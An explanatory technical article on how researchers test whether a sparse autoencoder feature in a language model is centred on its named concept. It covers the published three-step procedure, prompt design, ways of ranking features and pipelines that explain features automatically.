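# Testing whether a sparse autoencoder feature is centred on its named concept

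## What the test asks

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a language model. It rebuilds that activity from a very large set of parts, called features, using only a few at a time. Many features respond to something a person can recognise, such as a bridge, a country or a bug in computer code, and researchers name each one after what it seems to respond to. These names are guesses, so a feature labelled "Richard Feynman" may respond to Feynman, to physicists of his generation, or to something else that is true of him.

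A team at Anthropic introduced the test in *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, May 2024). They started from a concept, found the features that activated most strongly on it, had a language model explain those features, and asked a person whether each explanation put the concept at the centre. They wanted to know which concepts their features covered, for instance whether every major world city had one. The paper describes the procedure in only three numbered steps and a footnote.

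### From text to features

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words. For each token it keeps a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer adds its output to the vector, and researchers call the running total the residual stream. Information also moves from earlier tokens to later ones. So by the middle of the stack, the vector on the last token of "The physicist Richard Feynman" can hold a good deal of information about Feynman as well as the spelling of his name.

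A single neuron's activity can be hard to interpret because the neuron may respond to unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), the forerunner of the 2024 study, describes a neuron in a small model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Bricken and colleagues suspected that the cause was superposition, in which a network represents more things than it has neurons by giving each thing its own combination of neurons. If they are right, the meaningful unit is a direction in the space of neuron activity, and there are more of these directions than neurons, with only a few in use at any moment. They trained autoencoders with as many as 131,072 features on a layer of 512 neurons.

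The autoencoder has two halves. The encoder turns the model's vector $\mathbf{x}$ for one token into a number for each feature $i$:

$$f_i(\mathbf{x}) = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\mathbf{W}^{\mathrm{enc}}_{i,\cdot}\cdot\mathbf{x} + b^{\mathrm{enc}}_i\right)$$

Row $i$ of the encoder matrix is a pattern of weights. Its product with $\mathbf{x}$ measures how well the vector matches that pattern, the bias $b^{\mathrm{enc}}_i$ sets how good the match has to be, and ReLU replaces any negative result with zero. Most features therefore come out at exactly zero on most tokens. The decoder then tries to rebuild the vector from whatever is left:

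$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b}^{\mathrm{dec}} + \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{W}^{\mathrm{dec}}_{\cdot,i}$$

Column $i$ of the decoder matrix is the direction that feature $i$ contributes. Training adjusts both matrices to lower a loss with two terms, the error of the reconstruction and a penalty on the total amount of firing:

$$\text{loss} = \text{average over tokens of}\;\Big(\lVert \hat{\mathbf{x}}-\mathbf{x}\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i a_i(\mathbf{x})\Big)$$

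The constant $\lambda$ sets how heavily the penalty counts, and $a_i(\mathbf{x})$ is the activation of feature $i$. The language model itself stays frozen throughout.

A feature's activation is the quantity inside that penalty, the encoder output times the length (the norm) of the feature's decoder column:

$$a_i(\mathbf{x}) = f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\|\mathbf{W}^{\mathrm{dec}}_{\cdot,i}\|_2$$

A feature's activation is its encoder output multiplied by the length of its decoder column, because the encoder output alone has no fixed scale. An output of 3 with a column of length 2 adds exactly as much to the reconstruction as an output of 6 with a column of length 1 in the same direction, and the activation is 6 in both cases. If the penalty left out the column length, training could also shrink it without changing the reconstruction, by making every output smaller and every column longer. The definition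 directly affects the test, which ranks features by activation.

Training a sparse autoencoder produces a dictionary, the full set of features it has learned, identified only by number. Nobody chooses these features in advance. To find out what feature 31,164,353 represents, researchers look at the text on which it fires most strongly and describe what they see. When there are millions of features, they use a language model for most of this work.

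### What a label leaves open

Suppose a feature fires strongly on "Feynman" in the phrase "The physicist Richard Feynman". The feature is centred on Feynman only if it is a feature for him in particular. It could equally be a feature for mid-20th-century physicists, scientists in general, or surnames, since any of these features would fire on the same token.

A feature can fire on a concept without being centred on it. In the 2024 study, an average token activated somewhat under 300 features. If firing were enough, a single mention of Feynman could make dozens or hundreds of features count as Feynman features, including any that respond to capital letters or the ends of noun phrases.

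Templeton and colleagues give a real list of this kind for the word "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge". The most active feature is for the Golden Gate Bridge itself. The next four are for the word "bridge" in several languages, words in phrases that involve "Golden Gate", the word "Bridge" in the names of particular bridges, and landmarks such as Machu Picchu and Times Square. The landmark feature isn't specifically about this bridge. The "Golden Gate" feature may or may not count as being about it, depending on how its explanation is worded.

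A feature can also be a compound. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, trained a second autoencoder on the decoder directions of a first one and found that an "Einstein" feature broke down into parts that stood for "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". The sparsity penalty encourages compounds because one feature for "blue square" incurs a smaller penalty than separate features for "blue" and "square" that have to fire together. Being a compound doesn't disqualify the Einstein feature, provided that its explanation names Einstein, because the test concerns what activates a feature, and that may be perfectly clear for a compound. *MetaSAEs* (2026), which proposes a way to train features that resist such breakdown, acknowledges that the Einstein feature may still be a good use of a place in the dictionary.

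How much a wrong label matters depends on what people use features for, which is disputed. In *Position*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) review evaluations in which sparse autoencoders did worse than simple methods at detecting a concept or steering a model towards it, when the researcher knew the concept beforehand. They argue that sparse autoencoders are better suited to discovering concepts nobody thought to specify, such as what makes readers click on a headline. If they are right, accurate labels matter even more, because researchers doing that kind of work report the labels as their findings.

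### The three steps

The published procedure runs as follows.

1. Give the model a prompt that names the concept, for example "The physicist Richard Feynman", and record which features are active on the final token.
2. Take the five features with the highest activation. These are the candidate features. Pass each one to an automated pipeline in which a language model (Claude 3 Sonnet, in the original) writes a short explanation of what the feature fires on.
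3. Have a human rater read each of the five explanations and judge whether it makes the concept central.

The final token matters in the first step because the model processes text from left to right. It has not yet reached the surname at "Richard", so the phrase could still name Richard Nixon.

To judge whether a concept is central, the rater asks whether the explanation specifically indicates the concept, or some subset of it, "as the most important part of the feature". An explanation that reads "famous scientists" does not specifically indicate Feynman, however often he appears in the underlying text. An explanation that merely includes him in a list of examples also fails, because the concept has to be the most important part. The authors did accept, though only just, an explanation that singles him out among his contemporaries.

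Because the criterion allows subsets, it accepts a feature narrower than the concept, such as one that fires only on Feynman's lectures, but rejects a broader one that fires on all physicists. This suits a survey of breadth, which checks whether the dictionary has any feature specific to the concept. It is less suitable for someone who wants to detect every mention of Feynman, since a feature for his lectures would miss most of them.

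In the third step, the rater judges Sonnet's explanation of the feature and, under the published steps, doesn't go back to the text behind it. A positive verdict therefore depends on the explanation being true of the feature and the concept being central to the explanation, but the rater checks only the second. If Sonnet looked at passages about several physicists and wrote "Richard Feynman", a careful rater would still pass the feature. A vague explanation can also lead the rater to reject a feature that really was about Feynman.

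### The dictionaries of the 2024 study

Templeton and colleagues studied the March 2024 version of Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized production model. They trained their autoencoders on the residual stream at the middle layer for three reasons. The residual stream is smaller than the layers of neurons that feed it, so training on it takes less compute. They also expected the middle of the model to hold interesting, abstract features. Finally, a model may spread a single feature over several layers, and the residual stream sums the outputs of earlier layers, so it combines the pieces of the feature from those layers, though not from later ones.

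"Scaling Monosemanticity" trained three dictionaries, with about 1, 4 and 34 million features. It counted a feature as dead if the feature never fired over a sample of 10 million tokens, and the share of dead features rose steeply with dictionary size. The last column below is calculated from the other two.

| Dictionary | Features | Dead | Alive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1M | 1,048,576 | about 2% | about 1.0 million |
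| 4M | 4,194,304 | about 35% | about 2.7 million |
| 34M | 33,554,432 | about 65% | about 12 million |

The largest dictionary has 32 times as many features as the smallest but only about 11 times as many alive ones. Only alive features matter for the test, because a feature that never fires can't become a candidate. Whether a feature counts as alive depends partly on the sample size. A feature for something that appears once in a hundred million tokens would most likely not fire in a sample of ten million, so it would count as dead even if it worked perfectly.

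The dictionaries also don't capture everything in the layer. The authors report that the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the model's activity, so up to about a third of it may lie outside any feature. Because the test examines the dictionary, its results apply to the model only as far as the dictionary captures the model's activity. When the authors ran the test, larger dictionaries covered more of the concepts on their lists, but even the largest left gaps.

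### Central, specific, sensitive

Saying that a feature is "centred on Feynman" is a much weaker claim than saying that it fires when, and only when, Feynman comes up. Peng and colleagues set roughly the stronger standard when they define an interpretable feature as one whose values correspond to the presence or absence of a single concept. The three-step test checks only the weaker claim, and it helps to keep that question separate from two others.

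Centrality is a yes-or-no judgement about whether the explanation presents the concept, or a subset of it, as the most important part of the feature.

Specificity concerns the cases where the feature fires. How reliably is the concept present in them? As a probability it is

$$P(\text{concept present} \mid \text{feature fires}).$$

Sensitivity turns this round and starts from the cases where the concept is present. How reliably does the feature fire in them?

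$$P(\text{feature fires} \mid \text{concept present})$$

The answers come apart in almost every combination. The features in this table are invented, to show how.

| Invented feature | Feynman central? | Specific to him? | Sensitive to him? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fires on any mention of Feynman and little else | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Fires on Feynman only in passages about his lectures | Yes, as a subset | Yes | No |
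| Fires hardest on Feynman, weakly on many other physicists | Yes | Only when it fires strongly | Yes |
| Fires on "Feynman diagram"; the explanation reads "diagrams in particle physics" | No | Yes, in that his name is always there | No |
| Fires on every mid-20th-century physicist | No | No | Yes |

The feature that fires weakly on other physicists is likely to mislead, because its explanation comes from the text that activates it most strongly and so leaves out the weak firing. Templeton and colleagues saw something similar in their Golden Gate Bridge feature, which fired more weakly on other monuments and similar bridges.

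Low sensitivity is harder to spot, because the cases the feature misses are not among those shown. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a hypothetical feature that fires on the name "Tom", but only straight after "Hello". Every passage that activates it contains "Tom", so the pipeline will probably label it "Tom" and leave out the condition about "Hello". A rater given the concept "Tom" would call it central. The feature fires only on "Tom", but it misses nearly every occurrence of the name. The paper describes the same fault as a property of the label, which has high recall and low precision because it covers everything the feature fires on and much that it doesn't. The label would get a perfect score if the data used to check it also happened to contain "Tom" only after "Hello".

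Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, illustrate why this gap matters in practice with a feature for harmful requests. Studying the feature can reveal how a model handles harmful requests in general if it fires on all of them, but only how the model handles an arbitrary portion if it fires on just that portion. The activating examples look the same in both cases. Tian and colleagues found features that were easy to interpret but often failed to fire on matching text. Their definition differs slightly from the one above, because they measure how often a feature fires on text similar to its own activating examples, without using a named concept. The Tom feature might do quite well by that measure, because text modelled on its examples would tend to contain "Hello Tom".

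Templeton and colleagues also treated these as separate matters. They scored specificity for a handful of features with a separate rubric, and said that they had found sensitivity harder to measure rigorously at scale. The three-step test measures neither. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) treat any description of a feature as a hypothesis about its behaviour, and they rate a description that rests only on selected activating examples as weak evidence. A description reaches their middle grade only if it predicts whether the feature fires on new positive and negative examples. A verdict of "central" is weak evidence on that scale, because the human judgement in the third step doesn't test the description on any new text.

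## Choosing concepts and finding candidate features

The outcome of the test depends first on which concepts are chosen. Templeton and colleagues used 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals and foods (fruits and vegetables). They looked for concepts expressed by a single word with few other common meanings, and they wanted the words to range from very common to very rare in text.

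"Mercury" can mean a metal, a planet or a god, so features for the planet may take some of the five places meant for the metal. Such ambiguity also makes the count of how often a concept occurs less accurate, because the researchers counted by searching for the name with a space on either side. They acknowledge that the count for lead, for example, includes uses of the word unrelated to the metal.

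Requiring a single word also determines where to read the features, because the concept is complete at the end of the word. This requirement excludes New York, polar bears and sweet potatoes, as well as Richard Feynman and the Golden Gate Bridge, which the paper uses as examples. The rule about other meanings excludes oranges (also a colour) and turkeys (also a country).

The list is useful for comparing dictionaries because its concepts vary in frequency. If they were all well known, even a small dictionary might have features for nearly all of them, and if they were all obscure, even the largest might have almost none. Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that a sparse autoencoder recovers concepts that were very rare in its training data less reliably than common ones. Language, script and tokenization add further imbalances, so the same cities written in Amharic might give quite different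 results from their English names.

Lists like this leave out abstract and disputed concepts. No single word names inner conflict or insincere praise, and raters might disagree about what counts as either. Templeton and colleagues found features for both using other kinds of search. Coverage of the four lists therefore measures how well a dictionary covers concrete things with names, and it's a poor guide to how well the dictionary covers deception or power-seeking.

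A new list also needs a source of names. Cities, unlike the elements, don't form a closed set, and a list taken from a travel guide would favour places that people write about. One way to avoid this is to sort a large gazetteer by how often each name appears in a public corpus, then draw the same number of names from each frequency band. It's best to fix the list before looking at any features, because it is tempting to drop awkward cases afterwards. It also helps to check that the model has learned the concept. Templeton and colleagues did this for the London boroughs. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all of them, so a missing feature couldn't be explained by the model not having learned the borough.

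### Writing the prompt

The word "physicist" in "The physicist Richard Feynman" indicates what sort of thing the name refers to, which matters more for a name like "Phoenix" that could be a city or a mythical bird. But because information moves from earlier tokens to later ones, the word probably also makes features for physicists in general fire harder on "Feynman", and the rater will reject every one of them. A plainer phrase such as "The city of" strengthens competing features less. Comparing the shortlists from two wordings shows how much they depend on the phrase. Templeton and colleagues published this one prompt as an example but not the wording for their four lists, so outsiders can't check how much it affected them.

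They usually search for features at the last token of the prompt, but some features activate most strongly after that point. Their California feature activates most strongly on text after the word "California", rather than on the word itself, so a search using a prompt that ends at the name could easily miss it.

One remedy is to end the prompt with a full stop and read the features there. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, read the activity at that token in three language models because earlier studies had found that it captures the content of the preceding sentence. In simple sentences, the subject, verb and object alone accounted for more than 60% of the variance in activity there. The drawback is that features for punctuation and sentence endings are likely to fire there too.

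The tokenizer can also change the shortlist. A common city name may be a single token, while a rare one is split into several, the last of which may be a fragment found in hundreds of unrelated words. Some features respond to such fragments. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) describes one that fires on "gu" at the start of "guarana", "Gucci" and "Guillaume". Because rare names tend to be split more often, fragment features could take up more places on their shortlists and make rare concepts look less well covered than they are. Capitals and leading spaces can also change the token, so a report of results should give the exact prompt and its final token. Anthropic used a simplified tokenizer in its publication for proprietary reasons, so the published examples may not show the real token boundaries.

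It's also unwise to save time by listing many concepts in one prompt, because Templeton and colleagues found features that fire on a particular position in a list, whatever word is there.

### The five most active features

Fewer than 300 features are active on an average token, so a shortlist of five includes at least one in sixty of them. Templeton and colleagues didn't explain why they stopped at five, but it may have been to limit the workload. Their four lists contain between 400 and 800 concepts, so judging five explanations per concept means 2,000 to 4,000 judgements for each dictionary. A shortlist of ten would double that.

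Sorting features by activation favours those that fire strongly for any reason. Templeton and colleagues say that the top features on a prompt often relate to syntax, punctuation or specific words, and have no connection to the concept. In *Domain-Filtered Knowledge Graphs from Sparse Autoencoder Features*, Winnicki, Gnanasekaran and Darve (2026) also found that many highly active features on a biology textbook tracked punctuation, formatting or broad patterns of discourse. They had to filter these out before mapping the biology concepts.

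Ranking features by raw activation may put the right feature in sixth place, because features differ in their maximum activation. A feature that never exceeds 4 can be at its maximum on "Feynman" and still rank below a grammar feature at a tenth of its own maximum. Dividing each activation by the feature's highest recorded value would correct for this, but it would also favour features whose recorded maximum is low only because they have rarely fired.

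A cut at five may also be more likely to drop the right feature when the dictionary is large. Templeton and colleagues found one San Francisco feature in their smallest dictionary, two in the middle one and eleven in the largest. Those eleven could fill all five places. That is fine when the concept is San Francisco, since narrower features count, but when the concept is a small town nearby, they could push the town's own feature out of the top five.

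A small audit would show how often keeping only the top five explanations misses central features. For a few dozen concepts, the rater could also read some lower-ranked explanations, mixed in unmarked with the top five. If central features are often among the lower-ranked ones, five is too few. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) uses a similar baseline for models that control robots. It compares several rankings with a random draw of alive features, on the reasoning that a ranking that can't beat the random draw carries no useful signal.

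### Contrasting prompts

Elsewhere in their paper, Templeton and colleagues often searched with a set of prompts, which they sometimes had Claude write. They kept the features that were active on every prompt in the set and dropped any that were also active on "negative" prompts, which lacked the concept.

Negative examples were especially important for images, because some features fired strongly on many images regardless of content. In one case, after every feature active on an image of Taylor Swift was removed, the top features for an image of the Golden Gate Bridge were, in order, the bridge's own feature, two features for San Francisco places and phone numbers, and one for landmarks and nature trails.

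A negative prompt removes only the features it shares with the positive prompts. Templeton and colleagues asked the model questions such as "How do you feel?" and removed the features that also responded to a question about the weather. Most of the remaining features were about robots, ghosts, consciousness and similar topics, but the list still included features for quotation marks and words of negation.

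Keeping only features that fire on every positive prompt creates a different bias, towards sensitive features. A feature for Feynman's lectures would be dropped unless every prompt mentioned them, even though it would count as central in this test. It therefore makes more sense here to pool candidates from several prompts than to require each feature to appear in all of them.

Subtracting a feature's activation on a negative prompt is less strict than removing every feature that activates on it. *Predictive Prompt Analysis* (2025) uses a positive prompt that requests an example of a named thing and a negative prompt that is identical except that it leaves out the name. It ranks features by the difference in activation between the two and keeps the top few.

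Suppose the concept is Lisbon. This table shows the eight most active features on the last token of "The city of Lisbon", and how active the same features are on the last token of "The city of Vienna". The features and numbers are invented.

| Invented feature | Lisbon | Vienna | Difference | Rank before | Rank after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names that follow "city of" | 9.1 | 8.9 | 0.2 | 1 | 6 |
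| European capitals | 7.8 | 8.0 | −0.2 | 2 | 8 |
| Last word of a noun phrase | 6.9 | 6.8 | 0.1 | 3 | 7 |
| Portugal and the Portuguese | 6.2 | 0.0 | 6.2 | 4 | 1 |
| Place names in travel writing | 5.5 | 5.1 | 0.4 | 5 | 5 |
| Lisbon | 5.1 | 0.3 | 4.8 | 6 | 2 |
| Treaties named after cities | 3.4 | 0.6 | 2.8 | 7 | 3 |
| Words that begin with "Lis" | 2.6 | 0.0 | 2.6 | 8 | 4 |

Under the published rule, the Lisbon feature ranks sixth, and the rater sees only the top five explanations. None of those makes Lisbon central, so the rater records that the dictionary has no feature for the city. After subtraction the Lisbon feature ranks second, and the same rater records that the dictionary has one. Two less useful features also move up, one for treaties and one for a bit of spelling, but the rater can reject those. The subtraction should run over every active feature, since one from outside the top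 eight could easily score higher than the travel-writing feature's 0.4.

The choice between subtraction and removal matters because the Lisbon feature fires faintly (0.3) on Vienna, another European capital. Removing every feature that fires at all on the negative prompt would therefore discard it. The real Golden Gate Bridge feature similarly fires faintly on other monuments.

The extra prompt takes almost no compute to run, but the choice of prompt affects the result. Subtracting "The city of Porto" would push down the Portugal feature but probably bring back the one for European capitals, because Porto isn't a capital. Using several contrast prompts, and subtracting each feature's highest activation on any of them, would push down both features. Winnicki and colleagues did something similar on a larger scale. They compared their biology textbook with one on world history and one on geology,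 which helped to separate biology features from features for textbooks in general. A comparison between dictionaries should use the same contrasts for each one, and the resulting coverage isn't directly comparable with figures from the plain top-five rule.

### Averaging over the whole text

Another option is to average each feature's activation over all the tokens of a passage, which works well when the whole passage is about the concept. Templeton and colleagues did this with the first sentence of the Wikipedia article on the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages, and the bridge's feature had the highest average activation in every example they showed.

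Averaging a feature's activation over the prompt works less well on mixed text. A feature that reaches 8 on one token of a twenty-token prompt and is zero elsewhere averages 0.4, the same as a feature that stays at 0.4 throughout. Averaging also brings in features for the start-of-sequence token, a special token that precedes the text. Reading only the final token largely avoids this. Templeton and colleagues had this problem with a prompt in which John says he wants to be alone and the model has to complete "John feels". Several of the features with the highest average activation fired strongly on the start-of-sequence token. Excluding those, the top feature was for a need or desire to be alone, but the next two were for "be" in phrases like "want to be" and for the word "alone".

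*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) addresses a similar distortion in rankings of features by importance, caused by features aligned with the single direction in which the model's activity varies most. Excluding them from the ranking removed only 0.72% to 3.92% of alive features and required no retraining. Afterwards, dictionaries trained from different random starting points shared 77.5% to 96% of their fifty most important features. A similar blocklist could also improve a ranking by activation, but it would only catch features that rank highly for every concept.

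### Activation compared with attribution

A feature can fire strongly without doing much to what the model writes next. To measure its effect directly, researchers ablate it, which means that they set it to zero at one token, run the rest of the model and see how the prediction changes. This takes a separate run for every feature active at each position. Attribution estimates the same effect much more cheaply:

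$$\text{attribution}_i = a_i(\mathbf{x})\;\hat{\mathbf{d}}_i\cdot\nabla_{\mathbf{x}}\left(\ell_{\text{answer}}-\ell_{\text{baseline}}\right)$$

Here $\ell_{\text{answer}}$ and $\ell_{\text{baseline}}$ are the model's scores (its logits) for two possible next tokens, such as "Sacramento" and "Albany", and $\hat{\mathbf{d}}_i$ is the feature's decoder column scaled to length 1. The gradient measures how a small change to the vector $\mathbf{x}$ would shift the gap between the two scores. Its dot product with $\hat{\mathbf{d}}_i$ is the shift per unit of the feature, and multiplying that by the activation gives a linear estimate of how much of the gap would disappear if the feature were zero. A feature whose direction doesn't affect the gap gets an attribution of zero, however large its activation.

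Templeton and colleagues compared the measures on two prompts, the one about John and one that asks for the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. Activation correlated with the effect of ablation at about 0.12, and attribution at about 0.81. On the basketball prompt, only three of the ten most active features were among the ten with the largest ablation effects, compared with eight of the ten with the highest attribution. The Los Angeles Lakers and California features were among the five that mattered most for the answer, yet they ranked 70th and 97th by activation.

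Ablation measures how much a feature contributes to one particular answer, whereas the test concerns what a feature responds to, so these numbers are not a direct measure of how well ranking by activation works here. The prompt also never mentions California or the Lakers, so the model had to infer both, while the test names its concept outright. The results do show that a shortlist made by activation is a poor guide to what the model uses, but they come from two prompts, one of which the researchers call somewhat cherry-picked.

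Later evidence from four pairs of model and sparse autoencoder supports the same conclusion. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) show mathematically that how a feature's activation varies with a behaviour doesn't in general determine the effect of changing the feature. For single-feature ablations that had any effect, gradient estimates predicted its direction correctly in 91% to 97% of cases. Predictions from a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on activations, were correct in only 17% to 35%, which is worse than chance. In *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) at OpenAI also switched to attribution, after earlier selecting features by how much their activation differed between a model before and after a problematic round of training. They were looking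 for what drives a behaviour, and attribution is most useful for that purpose.

Attribution is awkward to use for a survey of concepts because it needs a next token to explain and a baseline token to compare it with, and a phrase like "The physicist Richard Feynman" has no obvious correct next token. A researcher would have to write a question for each concept, and the shortlist would then be biased towards features that help answer that question. When Templeton and colleagues changed their question about Kobe Bryant from the state capital to his team's biggest rival, the California feature no longer had much effect. With some baseline tokens, attribution also picked out features broadly related to trivia questions.

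### Searching labels and scoring with labelled examples

If a dictionary already has explanations, a researcher can search them for the concept and skip the prompt. In *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models*, Marcílio-Jr and Eler (2026) had a language model explain all 36,864 features of one dictionary, each from the 16 passages that activated it most. They then turned the explanations into vectors so that similar ones are close together. This requires one explanation per feature, which would mean about 12 million for the largest 2024 dictionary, compared with a few thousand for the three-step test.

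A label search can find a feature only through what its label mentions. *SAEVerbalizer* gives the example of a feature that fires consistently on the word "forever". Neuronpedia, a public website of features and explanations, labels it "lasting, enduring, eternal states", so a literal search for "forever" would miss it.

A label search creates a worse problem for this test, because it selects features whose explanations mention the concept, and the rater then uses those same explanations to judge whether the concept is central. One mistaken explanation could both put a feature on the shortlist and make it pass. Selecting features by activation at least guarantees that each one fired on the concept once.

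The most thorough method scores every feature against labelled examples, some with the concept and some without. *Steering Without Breaking* (2026) ranks features by Cohen's d, the gap between a feature's average activation on the target class and on a contrast class, divided by the typical spread within them. *ESSI* (2026), which works with images, uses a score that Cywiński and Deja introduced in 2025. Leaving out a small constant that prevents division by zero, it is

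$$\text{score}_i(c)=\frac{\mu_i(c)}{\sum_j \mu_j(c)}-\frac{\mu_i(\text{not }c)}{\sum_j \mu_j(\text{not }c)}$$

where $\mu_i(c)$ is the average activation of feature $i$ on the parts of images that show concept $c$, and the second term uses images of the other concepts. A feature that accounts for 4% of all activation on zebras and 1% on other things scores 0.03. Restricting the average to the labelled region keeps shared background out of the score. In text, the equivalent would be to average only over the tokens that refer to the concept.

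Such scores don't depend on one prompt, but somebody has to find and label examples for every concept, and the ranking also reflects whatever else those examples have in common. If all the Lisbon passages come from travel blogs, features for travel blogs will score well. Templeton and colleagues used labelled data in only one of their searches, where they fitted a linear classifier to a small set of secure and vulnerable code to find features that distinguished the two.

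A high score also shows only that a feature is correlated with the concept. *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which studies numerical summaries of places on Earth, counts a class as covered if at least one feature separates it from the rest with an AUROC of 0.60 or better. AUROC is the chance that a random example from the class scores higher than a random example from outside it, so 0.5 is no better than chance. The count also accepts features that score reliably lower on the class than outside it. The sparse autoencoders covered between 111 and 146 of 159 classes, while the raw embeddings covered 151. With a loose threshold, a representation can cover nearly every class even if none of its parts is specific to anything, so a rater still needs to judge what each shortlisted feature is about.

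## Explaining a feature from the text that activates it

The explainer is a language model that describes each shortlisted feature for the rater, using passages that activate the feature. The researcher shouldn't give it the concept for which the feature was shortlisted, because it might then interpret ambiguous passages as being about that concept.

Researchers first used this method on neurons. In 2023, Bills and colleagues at OpenAI had GPT-4 label every neuron in GPT-2 XL from text that strongly activated it (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025, *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*). Later that year, Bricken and colleagues applied it to sparse autoencoder features, showing the explainer model 49 examples from across each feature's activation range.

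### The pipeline

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) released a five-step, open-source pipeline and its prompts in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*.

1. Run a large body of text through the model and record how strongly each feature fires on each token. They used 10 million tokens of web text, in stretches of 256 tokens.
2. For each feature, store passages in which it fired, along with the activations, and keep some of them back for scoring.
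3. Cut each passage to 32 tokens, put delimiters around the tokens on which the feature fired, and list their activations underneath.
4. Show a set of these passages to the explainer and ask for a short description of what the marked tokens have in common.
5. Give the description to another language model, the judge, and measure how well it can use the description to predict where the feature fires in passages the explainer hasn't seen.

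A passage prepared this way might read "fog rolled under the «Golden Gate Bridge» before noon", followed by the values 5 for "Golden", 7 for "Gate" and 9 for "Bridge".

The wording of the prompt in step 4 can affect the rater's verdict. Its instructions are to summarise patterns, keep the description short, and avoid dwelling on examples of important tokens. These are sensible for labelling a whole dictionary, but they might encourage the explainer to describe forty passages about the Golden Gate Bridge as "famous bridges", which the rater would have to reject. For this test, it may be better to ask for the most specific description that still fits the passages. Feldhus and Kopf warn that descriptions are highly sensitive to both the prompt and the choice of explainer.

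Explanations are cheap enough to write several per feature. EleutherAI, the research group behind the pipeline, estimated in July 2024 that a million explanations from Claude 3.5 Sonnet would cost about $3,400. At that price, the 2,000 to 4,000 explanations needed for the four concept lists would have cost roughly $7 to $14, not counting the compute for running the corpus through the model. If explanations from two prompts lead to different verdicts on the same feature, the verdict depends on the wording and the feature needs a closer look.

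### Choosing the corpus, the examples and the context

The corpus determines which features the explainer can describe. In a dictionary of about 131,000 features, Paulo and colleagues found that 15% never fired on their 10 million tokens and 30% fired no more than 200 times. On text closer to the dictionary's training data, only 1% never fired and 15% fired fewer than 200 times. A feature for an obscure town is likely to fire rarely, so the explainer may have only a handful of passages to work from.

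A corpus can also lead to a misleading label for a frequent feature. Suppose the corpus is mostly European Union law, and nearly all the passages that activate a Lisbon feature are about the Treaty of Lisbon. The explainer would probably write "the Treaty of Lisbon", and the rater would have good reason to reject the feature as one for the city. Scoring the label on more passages from the same corpus wouldn't expose the mistake. Paulo and colleagues found that the features that fired were about equally easy to explain on either corpus, with median detection scores of 0.74 and 0.76, but these scores can stay high even when a label fits a feature only on the corpus used to write it.

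Adding examples improved detection scores only slightly. The median score rose from 0.71 with 10 examples to 0.74 with 40, and 60 examples did no better than 40. At each setting, scores for the middle half of the features spanned about 0.2, so the differences between features were much larger than the gain from extra examples.

Context length made little difference between 16 and 32 tokens, but the median detection score fell to 0.70 with 64. Paulo and colleagues nevertheless acknowledge that short passages hinder the explainer on features with complex patterns. For example, a feature might fire on "the city" only in articles about Lisbon, where the name appeared sixty tokens earlier. The explainer's 32-token passages would all contain "the city" but not "Lisbon", so it could not identify the city. One remedy is to rerun the explainer with longer passages for features whose short passages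 look uninformative.

### Sampling from the top or across the range

The choice of passages can reverse the conclusion about whether a feature is centred on its named concept. For example, an invented feature might fire most strongly on the Golden Gate Bridge and less strongly on other sights in San Francisco. The table uses five of its activating passages from each of ten equal groups, divided by strength.

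| Groups, from strongest to weakest | Passages sampled | About the bridge | About other sights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 2 to 5 | 20 | 10 | 10 (Alcatraz, Coit Tower) |
| 6 to 10 | 25 | 5 | 20 (cable cars, Alcatraz, Fisherman's Wharf) |

Which passages the explainer is given can change a dictionary's measured coverage of a concept, even though the dictionary stays the same. For example, if the explainer is given only the strongest passages, it describes a feature as "the Golden Gate Bridge", and the rater judges the bridge central. If it is given all fifty, it describes the same feature as "San Francisco landmarks", and the rater rejects it as a feature for the bridge.

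When Paulo and colleagues gave the explainer the strongest passages for one feature, it described the concept of a buffer, meaning something that separates or protects. When they gave it a random sample, it described words for separation together with "buff", "buffs" and "Buffy". The second explanation scored 0.93 on detection, compared with 0.74 for the first. The random sample also included buffets, rebuffs and the goalkeeper Gianluigi Buffon, so the letters "buff" may matter at least as much as the meaning, and neither explanation quite captures that. A rater looking for a buffer feature would have accepted the first explanation and had good reason to reject the second.

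Wider sampling can also make an explanation worse. For another feature, the passages that activated it most strongly led to an explanation about food and leftovers, which scored 0.89 on detection even though the scoring covered the full range of activations. A random sample of passages included so many weak activations that they hid the pattern. The resulting explanation, a vague account of tokens near prepositions and articles, scored 0.54, barely better than guessing.

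The choice of passages seems to matter little on average. The median detection score was 0.72 with top passages only and 0.74 with either random sampling or sampling evenly across the range. But for some features, like the two above, the gap was large, and it went in opposite directions. It seems safest to write one explanation from the strongest passages and another from the whole range, and show the rater both, unlabelled. If the concept is central only in the first explanation, the feature's weaker activations need checking before the feature counts as centred on that concept.

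### Detection and fuzzing

Bills and colleagues scored an explanation by simulation. A model read the explanation and predicted the activation on every token of a passage, and the researchers correlated its predictions with the real values. Simulation is slow and expensive. At EleutherAI's 2024 prices, scoring five passages for each of a million features with Claude 3.5 Sonnet would have cost about $96,000 by simulation and $2,540 by either detection or fuzzing, which are simpler methods.

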